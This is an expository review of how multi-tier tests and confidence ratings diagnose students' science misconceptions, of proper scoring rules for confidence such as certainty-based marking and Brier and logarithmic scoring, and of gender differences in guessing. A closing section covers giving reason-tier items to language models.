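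One strong misconception is that rain in an unpolluted area is neutral. It is slightly acidic, because carbon dioxide from the air dissolves in it. About 20% of the students called the rain neutral and gave the reason that rain is pure water, with an average confidence of 4.00. Another 33% called it neutral for a different reason, with an average confidence of 4.23. Hoe and Subramaniam suspect that the word "unpolluted" misled some students into thinking of the rain as chemically pure. But in an earlier Indian study by Banerjee, 79% of undergraduates and 71% of teachers also thought that rainwater is neutral.

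Confidence ratings make the most difference for ideas that are common but weakly held. About 36% of the students thought that acids are more dangerous than bases because they are more reactive. On a two-tier test, this would rank among the leading misconceptions, but Hoe and Subramaniam classified it as spurious because the average confidence was only 3.30. The belief that pH runs only from 1 to 14 was both common and strongly held, with 65% of students choosing it and an average confidence of 4.03. Textbook charts may be the source, and a teacher could correct it by pointing out that the scale extends further.

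Some beliefs are so close to a boundary between classes that their classification is uncertain. The 18 students who thought of rain as pure water had an average confidence exactly on the line between moderate and strong. The standard error of that average is about 0.18, so a different 18 students with the same belief could easily have put it in the lower class. The average for the belief about dangerous acids is also close enough to 3.5 that chance could have put the belief in the spurious class.

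The classes also depend on the item. Many students thought that no hydrogen or hydroxide ions remain after an acid and a base neutralise each other, although water always contains a few of both. This idea appeared in six wrong pairs across three items, with average confidence ranging from 3.64 to 4.41. Finding the same idea in three settings is probably better evidence of a real misconception than a high rating on one item.

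Averaging the two ratings also loses some of the information from the fourth tier. A student who rates the answer 6 and the reason 2 has the same average as a student who rates both 4, although the first student is unsure of the reason. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68, which is high, but Hoe and Subramaniam considered it too low to justify using one rating to fill in the other when it was missing.

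Altogether they found 30 misconceptions. That count is a little high, because it lists separately the ideas that pH depends only on an acid's strength and that pH doesn't depend on the acid's concentration. The evidence for both is the same 13 students choosing the same pair.

### An item with no right option

The last item in the test was a trick question about the pH of an acid solution, with no correct answer or reason among those listed. Students could write their own in a blank space. Before the test, the researchers had told them they might want to do so, but not for which item.

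Only 2 of the 92 students rejected the listed options in both tiers, and neither wrote an acceptable answer. About another 10% filled in one of the blanks. Nearly 70% chose one of two half-truths, that pH depends only on the acid's concentration or only on its strength. Hoe and Subramaniam suggest that students were fixed on the idea that a listed option must be right. The result also casts doubt on the blank options that some authors add to the reason tier, since students may rarely use them even when every listed option is wrong.

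The confidence ratings didn't reveal the problem either. Average confidence on the trick item was 3.58, slightly higher than on the test as a whole. Some students surely believed the half-truth they chose. Others may have picked the best option available and rated how well it compared with the rest.

The test's reliability was low. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items rank the same students, was 0.31 for answers, 0.38 for reasons and 0.44 for both together. Test developers often look for about 0.7. Hoe and Subramaniam explain that the items cover several sub-topics, so a student may do well on one and badly on another. They add that a diagnostic test isn't designed to spread out students' scores, and alpha falls when scores are close together. Other four-tier tests have had similar values.

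Both explanations are reasonable, but guessing would also lower alpha, and scores this close to chance suggest a lot of guessing. A teacher can still use the test to find which wrong ideas are common in a class, but the total score is too unreliable for ranking or grading individual students.

### What students mean by "confident"

For *Considerations for Designing Measures of Confidence* (2025), Koevoets-Beach, Kurdi and Balabanoff interviewed ten students at a US university who had recently completed two semesters of general chemistry. The students compared five ways of asking about confidence and five rating scales, then tried their preferred combination on a new question.

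The students distinguished sharply between confidence and understanding. When asked how confident they were, they thought about test-taking, such as how many options they had eliminated or how quickly they had answered. One student always felt confident by the end because of "process of elimination". When asked how well they understood the concept, they thought more about the chemistry. This is a serious problem for Hasan's table, because a student who is good at eliminating options can be very confident without having either knowledge or a misconception.

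The confidence scales also caused problems. One student pointed out that "confident" might mean 70 out of 100 to one person and 90 to another. Students liked having a middle option, but some used it to avoid deciding, and without it several would have rated themselves on the low side. A researcher who splits the scale into "sure" and "not sure" could therefore get different diagnoses just by adding or removing the middle option.

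For measuring misconceptions, Koevoets-Beach and colleagues recommend a confidence scale with four to six levels, each with a number and a description, and no neutral middle. They also suggest including a level for an informed guess and wording the confidence question around the concepts in the item. Most of this advice seems sensible, though it is based on ten people at one university. One drawback of asking about understanding is that students with a misconception may feel they understand the concept perfectly well, while students who do understand it may still doubt a particular answer.

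Some people are also surer than others whatever the question. Koevoets-Beach and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Hansen, who found that test-takers differ in how certain they tend to be, and that their knowledge doesn't fully explain the differences. Potgieter, Malatje and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 20 mechanics questions to 33 first-year students in South Africa (*Confidence versus Performance as Indicator of the Presence of Alternative Conceptions*, 2010). Cronbach's alpha was 0.72 for the answers and 0.93 for the confidence ratings, so students were more consistent in how sure they felt than in whether they were right. Part of the difference arises because a rating had four levels and an answer could only be right or wrong.

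In the Dutch test on the circulation, average confidence was 3.67 out of 5 for right pairs and 3.21 for wrong ones. When Versteeg and colleagues adjusted for each student's average confidence, the gap shrank from 0.46 to 0.27. A fixed confidence cut-off will therefore classify some students by temperament. If a bold student and a hesitant one make the same mistake for the same reason, the test may attribute a misconception only to the bold one.

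### Comparing ratings with written explanations

Potgieter and colleagues also directly tested Hasan's assumption that confident errors come from misconceptions, by asking the students to explain each answer in writing. Not every student did so, and on one question a third left the explanation out.

The first difficulty was choosing a cut-off. Confidence ratings ran from 0 to 3, and students who answered wrongly averaged below the midpoint of 1.5 on only one of the 20 questions. Under Hasan's rule, nearly every wrong answer would have counted as a misconception, so the researchers used the group's average of 2.2 instead.

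They then looked for questions with low scores and confident errors, and found three clear cases and two borderline ones. The written explanations confirmed a widespread misconception for two of the clear cases and one of the borderline ones. The exception among the three clear cases was a question in which a car tows a vehicle of twice its mass, and the student has to work out how this affects the acceleration. About half the students doubled the mass instead of tripling it. They understood the physics and were confident in their answer, but they had forgotten to include the car itself.

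The method also missed a question about an object moving upwards at constant speed, because 64% of the students got it right. But a third of the students wrote that motion needs an active force, which is a classic misconception.

Potgieter and colleagues got better results with Rasch models, which set a student's ability against an item's difficulty. A version for ratings treats confidence in the same way:

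ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = c − d − tₖ

Here Pₖ is the chance that the student chooses level k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance of the level below. The parameter c is the student's general readiness to feel sure, and d is how hard it is to feel sure on this item. The threshold tₖ is the extra confidence needed to move up to level k. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the step from "almost a guess" to "almost certain" can differ in size from the next step to "certain". It also separates a student's temperament from the item's effect on confidence.

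The researchers plotted each question's difficulty against the students' confidence in their answers and drew a line showing how confidence would fall as difficulty rose if students judged themselves well. On questions above the line, students were more confident than their results justified. On four questions, at least a third of the students had explained their answer with a misconception. All four were above the line, including the one that had not stood out in the raw figures.

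The extreme case was a question about a block pulled across a rough floor at constant speed by a force pointing partly upwards. Only 6% of the students got it right, yet confidence was higher than on any other question in the test. About half wrote that the pull must exceed friction because things move in the direction of the bigger force. Another 24% handled the horizontal forces correctly but forgot that the pull also acts upwards, so even here a good share of the confident errors were oversights.

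Rasch measures are a better guide to which questions deserve a closer look, but they don't diagnose individual students. The question about the towed vehicle was also above the line. A question about a ball leaving a curved channel was below it, even though 27% of the students explained their answer with the misconception that the ball keeps curving. Potgieter and colleagues suggest that misconceptions inflate confidence more than oversights do, so distance from the line might distinguish the two. This is still a guess, because the study had only 33 students and 20 questions.

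Comparisons between topics need similar caution. Planinić, Boone and colleagues (2006), in *Exploring Alternative Conceptions From Newtonian Dynamics and Simple DC Circuits*, used Rasch measures with 170 high-school students in Croatia. The students were much surer of their wrong answers about forces than of their wrong answers about electric circuits, and Planinić and colleagues concluded that misconceptions about forces are stronger. But the students were also surer of their right answers about forces. Everyday experience of pushing and pulling may make people confident about the whole topic, whether or not they are right.

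### Asking the same question again

If a confident error reflects a firm belief, the person should give the same answer a few weeks later. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, tested this with five surveys of American adults. Three covered politics. The other two, with 2,999 respondents in total, covered science and COVID-19, and each of their questions had two options. Respondents chose one and gave the chance that they were right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. They later answered the same questions again, and Graham calculated the probability they now gave to their original answer.

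On controversial subjects such as vaccines and genetically modified food, people who had been 100% certain of a right answer were still 93% certain of it on average when asked again, compared with only 77% for those who had been 100% certain of a wrong answer. Confident errors on uncontroversial subjects, such as the belief that lasers work by focusing sound waves, were at least as stable as most of those on controversial ones, so political loyalty isn't needed to produce them.

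Graham concludes that most confident errors are "miseducated" guesses. The person works out an answer on the spot from something misleading they happen to remember, feels sure of it, and may reason differently next time. This fits the idea that many students have no single settled view of force. It would also explain why a teacher might find a strong misconception one week and not the next.

The evidence doesn't rule out firm misconceptions, since 77% is well above the 50% expected from guessing. The average could be the same if about half of these people firmly believed the wrong answer and the rest were guessing. School students who have just studied a topic may hold steadier ideas than adults answering an online survey. But even a rating of complete certainty is weaker evidence of a misconception than Hasan's table implies, and two confident errors some weeks apart would be much more convincing.

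Ordinary three-tier and four-tier tests don't reward students for rating their confidence honestly, unlike schemes where marks depend on confidence. Students may therefore rate carelessly, but this is unlikely to be the whole problem. Graham found a similar gap in confidence between right and wrong answers with a method that gave respondents a chance of winning money for reporting their true confidence.

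Practice with the scale seems to help. In one experiment, respondents read four short descriptions of a person answering a question about the price of gas and guessed how certain that person was. They then learned which level of certainty was appropriate and why. The exercise took 60 to 90 seconds and made the ratings of false beliefs about 40% more stable. A teacher could do something similar before a four-tier test.

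## Scoring rules that penalize guessing and reward honest confidence

An examiner can give students a reason to judge their confidence honestly by making marks depend on it. The simplest way is to deduct marks for wrong answers, which requires no confidence rating but makes students decide whether they are sure enough to answer.

### The correction for guessing

Suppose a question has k options. A right answer earns 1 mark, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 1/(k − 1). A student who guesses blindly is right 1/k of the time, so the average mark for a blind guess is

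1/k − (1 − 1/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0

*Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* describes a cell biology exam that used this rule. For a wrong answer, students lost a full mark on questions with two options, half a mark with three, a third with four and a quarter with five.

Over a whole test, the score is R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. Shuford and Massengill (1966) derive this formula in *Decision-Theoretic Psychometrics*. A student who knows K of the N answers and guesses blindly at the rest can expect R = K + (N − K)/k right answers. Since N = R + W, solving for K gives the formula. The corrected score therefore estimates how many answers the student knew.

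The estimate is accurate only if the student guesses blindly among all the options whenever they don't know the answer, has average luck and is never misinformed. Shuford and Massengill thought such cases very rare, and research on misconceptions suggests the same. On a 40-question test with four options per question, a student who knows 30 answers and has misconceptions about the other ten gets 30 − 10/3 = 26.7, less than the 30 they knew.

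When a wrong answer loses 1/3 of a mark, students with partial knowledge still gain by guessing. A student who can rule out one of four options and guesses among the other three gains 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/9 of a mark on average. Ruling out two options raises the gain to 1/3 of a mark. An examiner who tells these students not to guess is therefore giving them bad advice.

Written answers don't solve the problem either. Shuford and Massengill point out that a student who can think of two possible answers to a fill-in-the-blank question still has to choose between them, as on a multiple-choice question.

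### Setting a threshold

An examiner who wants students to abstain unless they are fairly sure needs a larger penalty. If p is the chance of being right and c is the penalty for being wrong, answering is worth p − (1 − p)c on average. That is more than the zero for a blank only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make this threshold equal to some chosen value t, the examiner sets

c = t/(1 − t)

| Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Penalty for a wrong answer |
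|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 3 |
| 9/10 | 9 |

The classical correction is the case t = 1/k, where students need only do better than a blind guess. The first row of the table shows this case for a question with four options.

An examiner can also reward blanks. Shuford and Massengill describe a family of rules that give 1 mark for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and q for a blank, so answering raises the expected mark only when p exceeds q. Subtracting q from every mark and dividing by 1 − q turns this into the penalty rule with t = q. Ordinary scoring sets q = 0, so a student should never leave a blank. Shuford and Massengill recommend setting q above one half, so that students answer only when they think they are more likely to be right than wrong.

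A single threshold still gives little information about how confident a student is. With t = 3/4, a student who is 76% sure and one who is 99% sure should both answer, and both lose 3 marks if they are wrong.

### Certainty-based marking

Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* describes a scheme with two thresholds, developed at University College London (UCL) and now known as certainty-based marking. After each answer, the student chooses a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3. A right answer earns that number of marks, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6 marks, respectively.

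| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 | −1.5 | 2.1 |

Levels 1 and 2 give the same expected mark when p = 4p − 2, so p = 2/3. Levels 2 and 3 give the same expected mark when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, so p = 0.8. A student should therefore choose level 1 when the chance of being right is below 67%, level 2 when it is between 67% and 80%, and level 3 when it is above 80%. A student with a 50% chance who chooses level 3 loses 2 marks on average compared with level 1, and a student with a 90% chance who chooses level 1 loses 1.2 marks on average compared with level 3. Level 1 carries no penalty, so students have no reason to leave a question blank.

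Moodle, a software package for online courses, also supports the scheme. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* explains that the levels are defined by marks and probabilities because words such as "sure" mean different things to different people.

Gardner-Medwin tried the scheme on a bank of 376 true-or-false physiology questions for medical students to use in revision. In 107 sessions, students were right 56% of the time at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure is within the range for which that level is the best choice, so the students as a group had good *calibration*: their stated confidence agreed with how often they were right. In four sessions, however, accuracy at level 3 was far below the 80% needed to justify choosing it.

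These students did much better than the Singapore students who took the four-tier test on acids and bases, whose confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The marks may have encouraged more careful ratings, but the medical students also had easier questions, had chosen to take part and saw their result after every answer.

Final scores under the scheme look discouragingly low, because a student who gets 80% of the answers right typically gets only half the maximum marks. Moodle's guide therefore suggests adding a small bonus to the ordinary percentage. A student with 80% right who chose the same confidence level for every answer would average at most 1.2 marks per question. If the student averages 1.5 instead, the bonus is a tenth of the difference, which is 0.03, or 3 percentage points, and the final score is 83%. Students who misjudge what they know can get a negative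 bonus.

Like Hasan's ratings, certainty-based marking doesn't detect false positives. An examiner could apply the scheme to a two-tier item by asking how sure the student is of the answer and reason together, and giving marks only when both are right.

### From Hevner to proper scoring rules

Certainty-based marking shows only which of three ranges a student's confidence falls in, but other rules let the student state any probability. *The Use of Confidence Testing in Objective Tests* (Echternacht, 1971) traces tests that ask for confidence back to a method Hevner published in 1932. *Confidence Testing* (Cowley, 1970) reports that most early attempts failed and that many used scoring that rewarded students for pretending to be certain.

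Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, mention a more recent scheme with the same flaw. It added the student's stated confidence to the score after a right answer and subtracted it after a wrong one. A student who has a chance p of being right and states confidence r expects to score pr − (1 − p)r = (2p − 1)r. If p is above one half, the student maximizes this by stating r = 1. For example, a student who is 60% sure expects 0.12 marks for stating 60% and 0.2 for stating 100%.

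The remedy is a *proper scoring rule*, under which students get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. In the early 1960s, van Naerssen in the Netherlands, de Finetti in Italy, Toda in Japan and Roby in the United States worked out such rules independently. De Finetti, a mathematician who held that probabilities are degrees of belief, applied the idea to test questions in a 1965 paper on levels of partial knowledge. In 1966, Shuford, Albert and Massengill brought this work together in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*. They required that students at any level of knowledge get their best expected score if and only if they are honest. Rules that meet this condition are now called *strictly* proper. Certainty-based marking is proper but not strictly proper, since a student who is 85% sure and one who is 95% sure should choose the same level.

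### The Brier and logarithmic rules

The Brier rule, which meteorologists use to judge forecasts, is a penalty, so lower is better. If a student says that an answer has a chance r of being right, the penalty is

(r − x)²

where x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To see why honesty is best, suppose the true chance is p. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

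The second term doesn't depend on r, so the student's report can't change it. The first is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating confidence raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference between r and p. An honest student can lower the expected penalty further only by learning more, which moves p towards 0 or 1.

The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln r if the answer is right and ln(1 − r) if it is wrong. The expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, where the score is highest. Reversing the sign of the score makes the rule a penalty too, which allows a comparison:

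| Stated chance of being right | Brier penalty if right | Brier penalty if wrong | Logarithmic penalty if right | Logarithmic penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The rules differ most in how they penalize confident errors. The Brier rule penalizes a student who is wrong at 99% confidence only about a fifth more than one who is wrong at 90%, while the logarithmic rule penalizes the first student twice as much. As Gardner-Medwin points out, certainty-based marking is close to the logarithmic rule on true-or-false questions, except that its penalty is capped at 6 marks.

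Some university courses use the logarithmic rule in exams. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes an exam in Texas with 15 questions and four options each. Students give every option a probability, and the score for each question is 6.67 + 4.81 ln r, where r is the probability they gave to the right option. Spreading the probability evenly earns zero. Putting 97% on the right option earns 6.5 points, while putting 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the others loses 15.5.

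A student who assigns the right option zero probability scores minus infinity and has to drop the course or fail it. To prevent accidents, students can ask in advance for every zero to count as a small number such as 0.001. Bickel defends the infinite penalty by arguing that nobody should be completely certain in a timed exam, especially when the wrong options are based on common, tempting mistakes.

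With more than two options, the rules can also rank students differently. The Brier penalty adds up the squared errors for all the options, including the wrong ones. A student who puts 40% on the right option and 60% on one wrong option gets a penalty of 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Another student who puts only 30% on the right option and spreads the rest evenly over three wrong options gets about 0.65. The second student scores better despite putting less on the right option. Bickel calculated from five years of exams at Stanford that about 6% of students on a typical question would have scored below someone who had given the right option a lower probability.

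This can't happen under the logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability given to the right option. Shuford and colleagues proved that, with more than two options, it is the only smooth proper rule with this property, and McCutcheon (2019), in *In favor of logarithmic scoring*, showed that the smoothness condition is unnecessary. Bickel considers the property a strong reason to prefer the logarithmic rule, partly because students would complain about the alternative. But a teacher looking for misconceptions may prefer the Brier rule, because the first student's 60% on one wrong option suggests a wrong idea, while the second student mostly just doesn't know.

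### Do the marks become more reliable?

Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, compared certainty-based marks with the plain number of right answers in 17 medical exams at UCL. Each exam had 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students, who had practised the scheme beforehand. Cronbach's alpha was 0.924 for certainty-based marks and 0.887 for the number right. Gardner-Medwin also correlated students' scores on the odd-numbered questions with their scores on the even-numbered ones:

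| Score on one half of the exam | Score it predicts on the other half | Correlation, all students | Correlation, weakest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number right | Number right | 0.814 | 0.428 |
| Certainty-based marks | Certainty-based marks | 0.859 | 0.560 |
| Certainty-based marks | Number right | 0.829 | 0.460 |

The improvement for the weakest third is useful because most pass-fail decisions concern these students. But some of it may have little to do with physiology. A score that includes confidence could be consistent partly because students' temperaments are consistent. The last row avoids this problem because the predicted score doesn't include confidence. There the improvement is about a third as large for the whole class and a quarter as large for the weakest third. The rest of the improvement could reflect temperament, or a real and stable skill at judging one's own knowledge,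 which the scheme is meant to reward.

The figures also come from a version of the scheme that reduced the penalty for poor calibration. Gardner-Medwin raised the scores of students who had consistently chosen too high or too low a confidence level, by 1.2% on average, so that nobody could blame a fail on poor calibration.

*Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (Gardner-Medwin, 2013) tested the small bonus that Moodle recommends, also on 17 UCL exams. Adding it to the percentage of right answers raised the correlation between exam halves from 0.80 to 0.86, as much as making the exam 57% longer would have. For predicting the percentage of right answers alone, the gain was 16%.

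Results with less experienced students are less encouraging. Cowley gave biology tests to 300 school students in Manitoba, some of whom spread their confidence over the options. Their confidence scores correlated only 0.4 with their school biology marks, compared with 0.7 when the same responses were scored conventionally. Students also found the procedure harder to follow than an ordinary test. Practice with the scheme doesn't necessarily help students learn, either. In the cell biology course, certainty-based practice tests made students appreciate the course more but didn't improve their exam scores.

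### A continuous scale at Örebro

Karlsson and Lunander, at Örebro University in Sweden, wanted a strictly proper rule that students would find easy to understand. Under their rule, a student who states confidence x and is right earns x marks. The penalty has to make honesty the best choice. If f(x) is the mark for a wrong answer, the expected mark is px + (1 − p)f(x). For this to be highest at x = p, its slope there must be zero:

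p + (1 − p)f′(p) = 0, so f′(x) = −x/(1 − x)

Integrating gives f(x) = x + ln(1 − x) + C. They chose the constant C so that an honest blind guess earns zero marks on average, so C is about −0.05 for four options. A wrong answer then loses 0.24 marks at 50% confidence, 1.45 at 90% and 3.66 at 99%. At 100% the formula gives an infinite penalty, which they replaced with a penalty of 5 marks.

They tried the rule on 126 students in a basic statistics course, with 20 questions and a printed table of penalties. The median student was right 66% of the time and had an average confidence of 67%. These figures are close partly because opposite errors offset each other in the average. Students tended to be overconfident when they claimed to be very sure and underconfident when they claimed to be unsure.

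Karlsson and Lunander then estimated how many marks each student would have earned with perfect calibration. The median loss from misjudging one's own knowledge was about 1 mark out of 20, and a quarter of the students lost no more than a third of a mark. One student lost almost 42 marks, and presumably the same student had the lowest total, −41. These estimates are rough because they depend on a curve fitted to at most 20 answers per student. But they show that a rule with little effect on most students' marks can drastically lower the marks of a few who are badly overconfident.

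### Risk aversion, prizes and pass marks

All these rules assume that students want the highest expected mark. A student who dislikes risk may prefer a safer mark to a higher expected one, and will then understate their confidence. Bickel argues that this matters little when each question is a small part of the course. By his estimate, a student with a reasonable tolerance for risk should shift a stated probability by no more than 0.03 under the logarithmic rule. Students probably can't judge their beliefs more finely than that.

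Pass marks and prizes are harder to deal with because they can reward students for misstating their confidence. Suppose a student under certainty-based marking needs 3 more marks to pass, has one question left and is 50% sure of the answer. The honest level is 1, but that guarantees a fail, while level 3 gives an even chance of passing. A student who needs only 1 more mark should choose level 1 even when 90% sure, since a higher level wouldn't improve the chance of passing. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, examined how cutoff scores and prizes might affect students.

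Competition encourages exaggeration too. Bickel cites Lichtendahl and Winkler's finding that forecasters competing under the quadratic rule, another form of the Brier rule, should give more extreme probabilities than they believe. At Örebro, the best fifth of the students earned five extra points towards the course exam, the next fifth four, and so on, so some of the overconfidence at the top of the scale may have been strategic.

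### Who leaves questions blank

Penalties can also favour people who are willing to guess. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, tested this in an experiment with 406 men and women. When there was no penalty for wrong answers, everyone answered every question. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge, as expected when guessing raises scores on average.

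The same pattern appears in large real tests. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, analysed about 10,000 maths tests in which half the questions gave a mark for a blank answer. Women left significantly more blanks than men on those questions, which lowered their scores. Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, found that this reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest students and in maths, social science and chemistry.

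Other studies show that the effect isn't universal. In data from the Turkish college admissions test, Atwater and Saygin (2020) found that women skipped more questions than men only in the quantitative tracks. WIA Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024) describes a high-stakes exam on which women skipped more than men in the top half of the candidates, while men skipped more in the bottom fifth. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports an experiment in which more than 500 students at a Spanish university answered one part of a microeconomics exam with penalties and another without. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties.

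Most of this evidence concerns a choice between answering and leaving a blank. Certainty-based marking also lets a hesitant student answer at level 1 with no risk. In Gardner-Medwin's revision sessions, men chose level 3 for 58% of their answers and women for only 31%. Boldness may not explain the whole gap, because the men also knew more, and at level 3 they were right 82% of the time, compared with 85% for the women. *Confidence-Based Marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2005) reports no evidence of gender bias among practised students.

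At Örebro, women were more overconfident than men, which contradicts most earlier research. They also scored lower, with a median of 3.4 marks compared with 5.8 for men. Perfect calibration would have raised the medians to 4.6 and 7.0, leaving the gap unchanged at 2.4 marks. So the women's lower scores seem to come mostly from their answers rather than their confidence ratings.

In *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy*, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026) report the most striking result in women's favour. They paid students at Georgia State University to solve puzzles from a well-known intelligence test, each with eight possible answers. Some students had to pick one answer. Others could spread 80 tokens over the eight answers and were paid by a quadratic rule. Putting every token on the right answer earned $2, putting them all on a wrong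 answer earned nothing, and spreading them evenly guaranteed $1.13.

Women did much better when they could spread their tokens, and Petrova (2026), in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, reports that they outperformed the men. Harrison and colleagues conclude that women are more intelligent than men. That is a large claim to base on earnings under one payment rule, and it depends on counting the skill of judging one's own certainty as part of intelligence. The tokens didn't raise accuracy overall, but the experiment suggests that women's disadvantage under penalties comes from having to choose between guessing and leaving an answer blank, and that a finer confidence scale can remove it. In Cowley's much older study, boys and girls also differed clearly under conventional scoring but not under confidence scoring.

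Examiners can also let students cross out the options they think are wrong, which gives credit for partial knowledge without asking for a probability. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared this with the usual penalty for wrong answers. With elimination, the share of students who left at least one question blank fell by 28 percentage points on average, though grades didn't rise.

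### The case for counting right answers

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, argue that examiners should drop penalties and count only right answers. One of their reasons is that the classical correction fails to discourage guessing. On average, a blind guess scores the same as a blank and an informed guess scores higher, so a rational student never has a reason to abstain. Students who obey an instruction not to guess tend to score lower than those who ignore it.

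This argument doesn't apply to a penalty of t/(1 − t) with t well above 1/k, because an unsure student then does better by abstaining. It also doesn't apply to certainty-based marking, where students are supposed to answer every question.

The rest of their case is harder to answer. Students differ in their aims and in how well they judge their own uncertainty, and questions can be ambiguous. Any rule that depends on a student's judgement of probability will turn some of these differences into differences in marks. When examiners count only right answers, every student can follow the same simple strategy of answering everything. The results from Baldiga and Chile support this view, as does the case of the Örebro student who lost 42 marks. For a competitive entrance exam with unpractised candidates, counting only right answers seems safer.

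It gives a teacher much less information, though. Bickel's example is a question with two options. A student who is 85% sure of the right one gets the same mark as a student who is 51% sure. A student who is 49% sure gets nothing, despite knowing almost as much as the student who is 51% sure.

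## Asking a language model for its reason

A tester can give a language model a two-tier item almost unchanged. The model answers "true" or "false" to the magnesium oxide question and picks a reason, and pair scoring works as it does for students. Like students, models can be right for bad reasons. *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (Yan, Sawada and Goyal, 2025) gives an example from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. On a school science question about the atom, Phi-4 compared the four options and chose the right one. When the researchers hid the options, it wrote that the nucleus is not part of the atom.

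### How a model differs from a student

A model's training data may include published tests, such as the Force Concept Inventory (in print since 1992), along with their answer keys and articles explaining the reasons. A model that had memorised this material would give both the right answer and the right reason, so a reason tier gives little protection against mistaking memorisation for understanding.

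One remedy is to write new items, as *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) does for relativity in classical mechanics. Another is to change the physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave three models observations from an imaginary world in which force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), rather than mass times acceleration (F = ma) as in the real world, and the models had to work out the rules and write them down. The common student belief that motion needs a force would be correct in that imaginary world.

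The models passed 6 of 15 trials: Claude 3 of 5, GPT-5.5 2 of 5 and Gemini 1 of 5. Five trials each are too few to rank them. Only Gemini's failures resemble a misconception, because it fell back on F = ma in four of its trials. GPT-5.5 found the right rules every time but in three trials wrote them as a redundant, disorganised list.

Familiar material can therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) compared three generations of models on university physics. The first generation scored above 85% in classical and quantum mechanics, although ChatGPT-4o got 56% in electromagnetism. One question required the inverse Lorentz transformation, which converts a moving observer's measurements back to the original frame. Early models used the standard transformation instead, probably because physics texts print it far more often.

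Stronger models still make this kind of mistake. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7% on questions about quantum field theory. The weaker models made mostly conceptual errors. These were uncommon among the stronger models, which instead miscalculated, answered a different question or used a familiar textbook result instead of the one they needed. A list of wrong reasons collected from students would leave out most of these errors. A better list for a strong model might include well-known results that don't apply.

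Models don't easily imitate students' errors, even on request. *Novice Learner and Expert Tutor* (Liu, Sonkar and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on school maths questions in which most of the wrong options matched a known misconception. GPT-4 answered 94.8% correctly. When it was given a description of a misconception and told to answer as a student who held it, it chose the matching wrong option only 61.7% of the time. This doesn't show what errors GPT-4 makes when it isn't asked to imitate a student, but it is a reason not to assume that they are the same as students' errors.

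The main advantage of testing a model instead of students is repetition. Students remember a question and get tired, but a tester can put the same question to a model hundreds of times in separate conversations, changing one word at a time. Asking follow-up questions in separate conversations also keeps one question from hinting at the answer to another, a problem that Yasuda and colleagues had to manage by ordering their questions carefully. But a thousand runs of one model, unlike a class of a thousand students, show how consistent that model is, and it may make the same mistake every time.

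### Listed reasons, free rationales and separate probes

A reason tier for a model can take three forms:

| Form | What the model does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed reasons | Picks a reason from a list | Marking is exact and cheap | The list gives clues and leaves out errors nobody expected |
| Free rationale | Writes its own reason | Unexpected errors can come to light | Someone has to grade the text |
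| Separate probes | Answers a question about each fact the answer needs | Marking is exact, and the probes can't give hints | Knowing the facts doesn't mean using them |

When a model chooses from listed reasons, the length of the list matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues also showed GPT-4 a student's wrong answer and asked which misconception explained it. GPT-4 was right 91.9% of the time with four misconceptions to choose from, but only 39.8% of the time with 100. The three wrong choices in the short list were drawn at random from a pool of 319, so many probably concerned a different topic and were easy to rule out.

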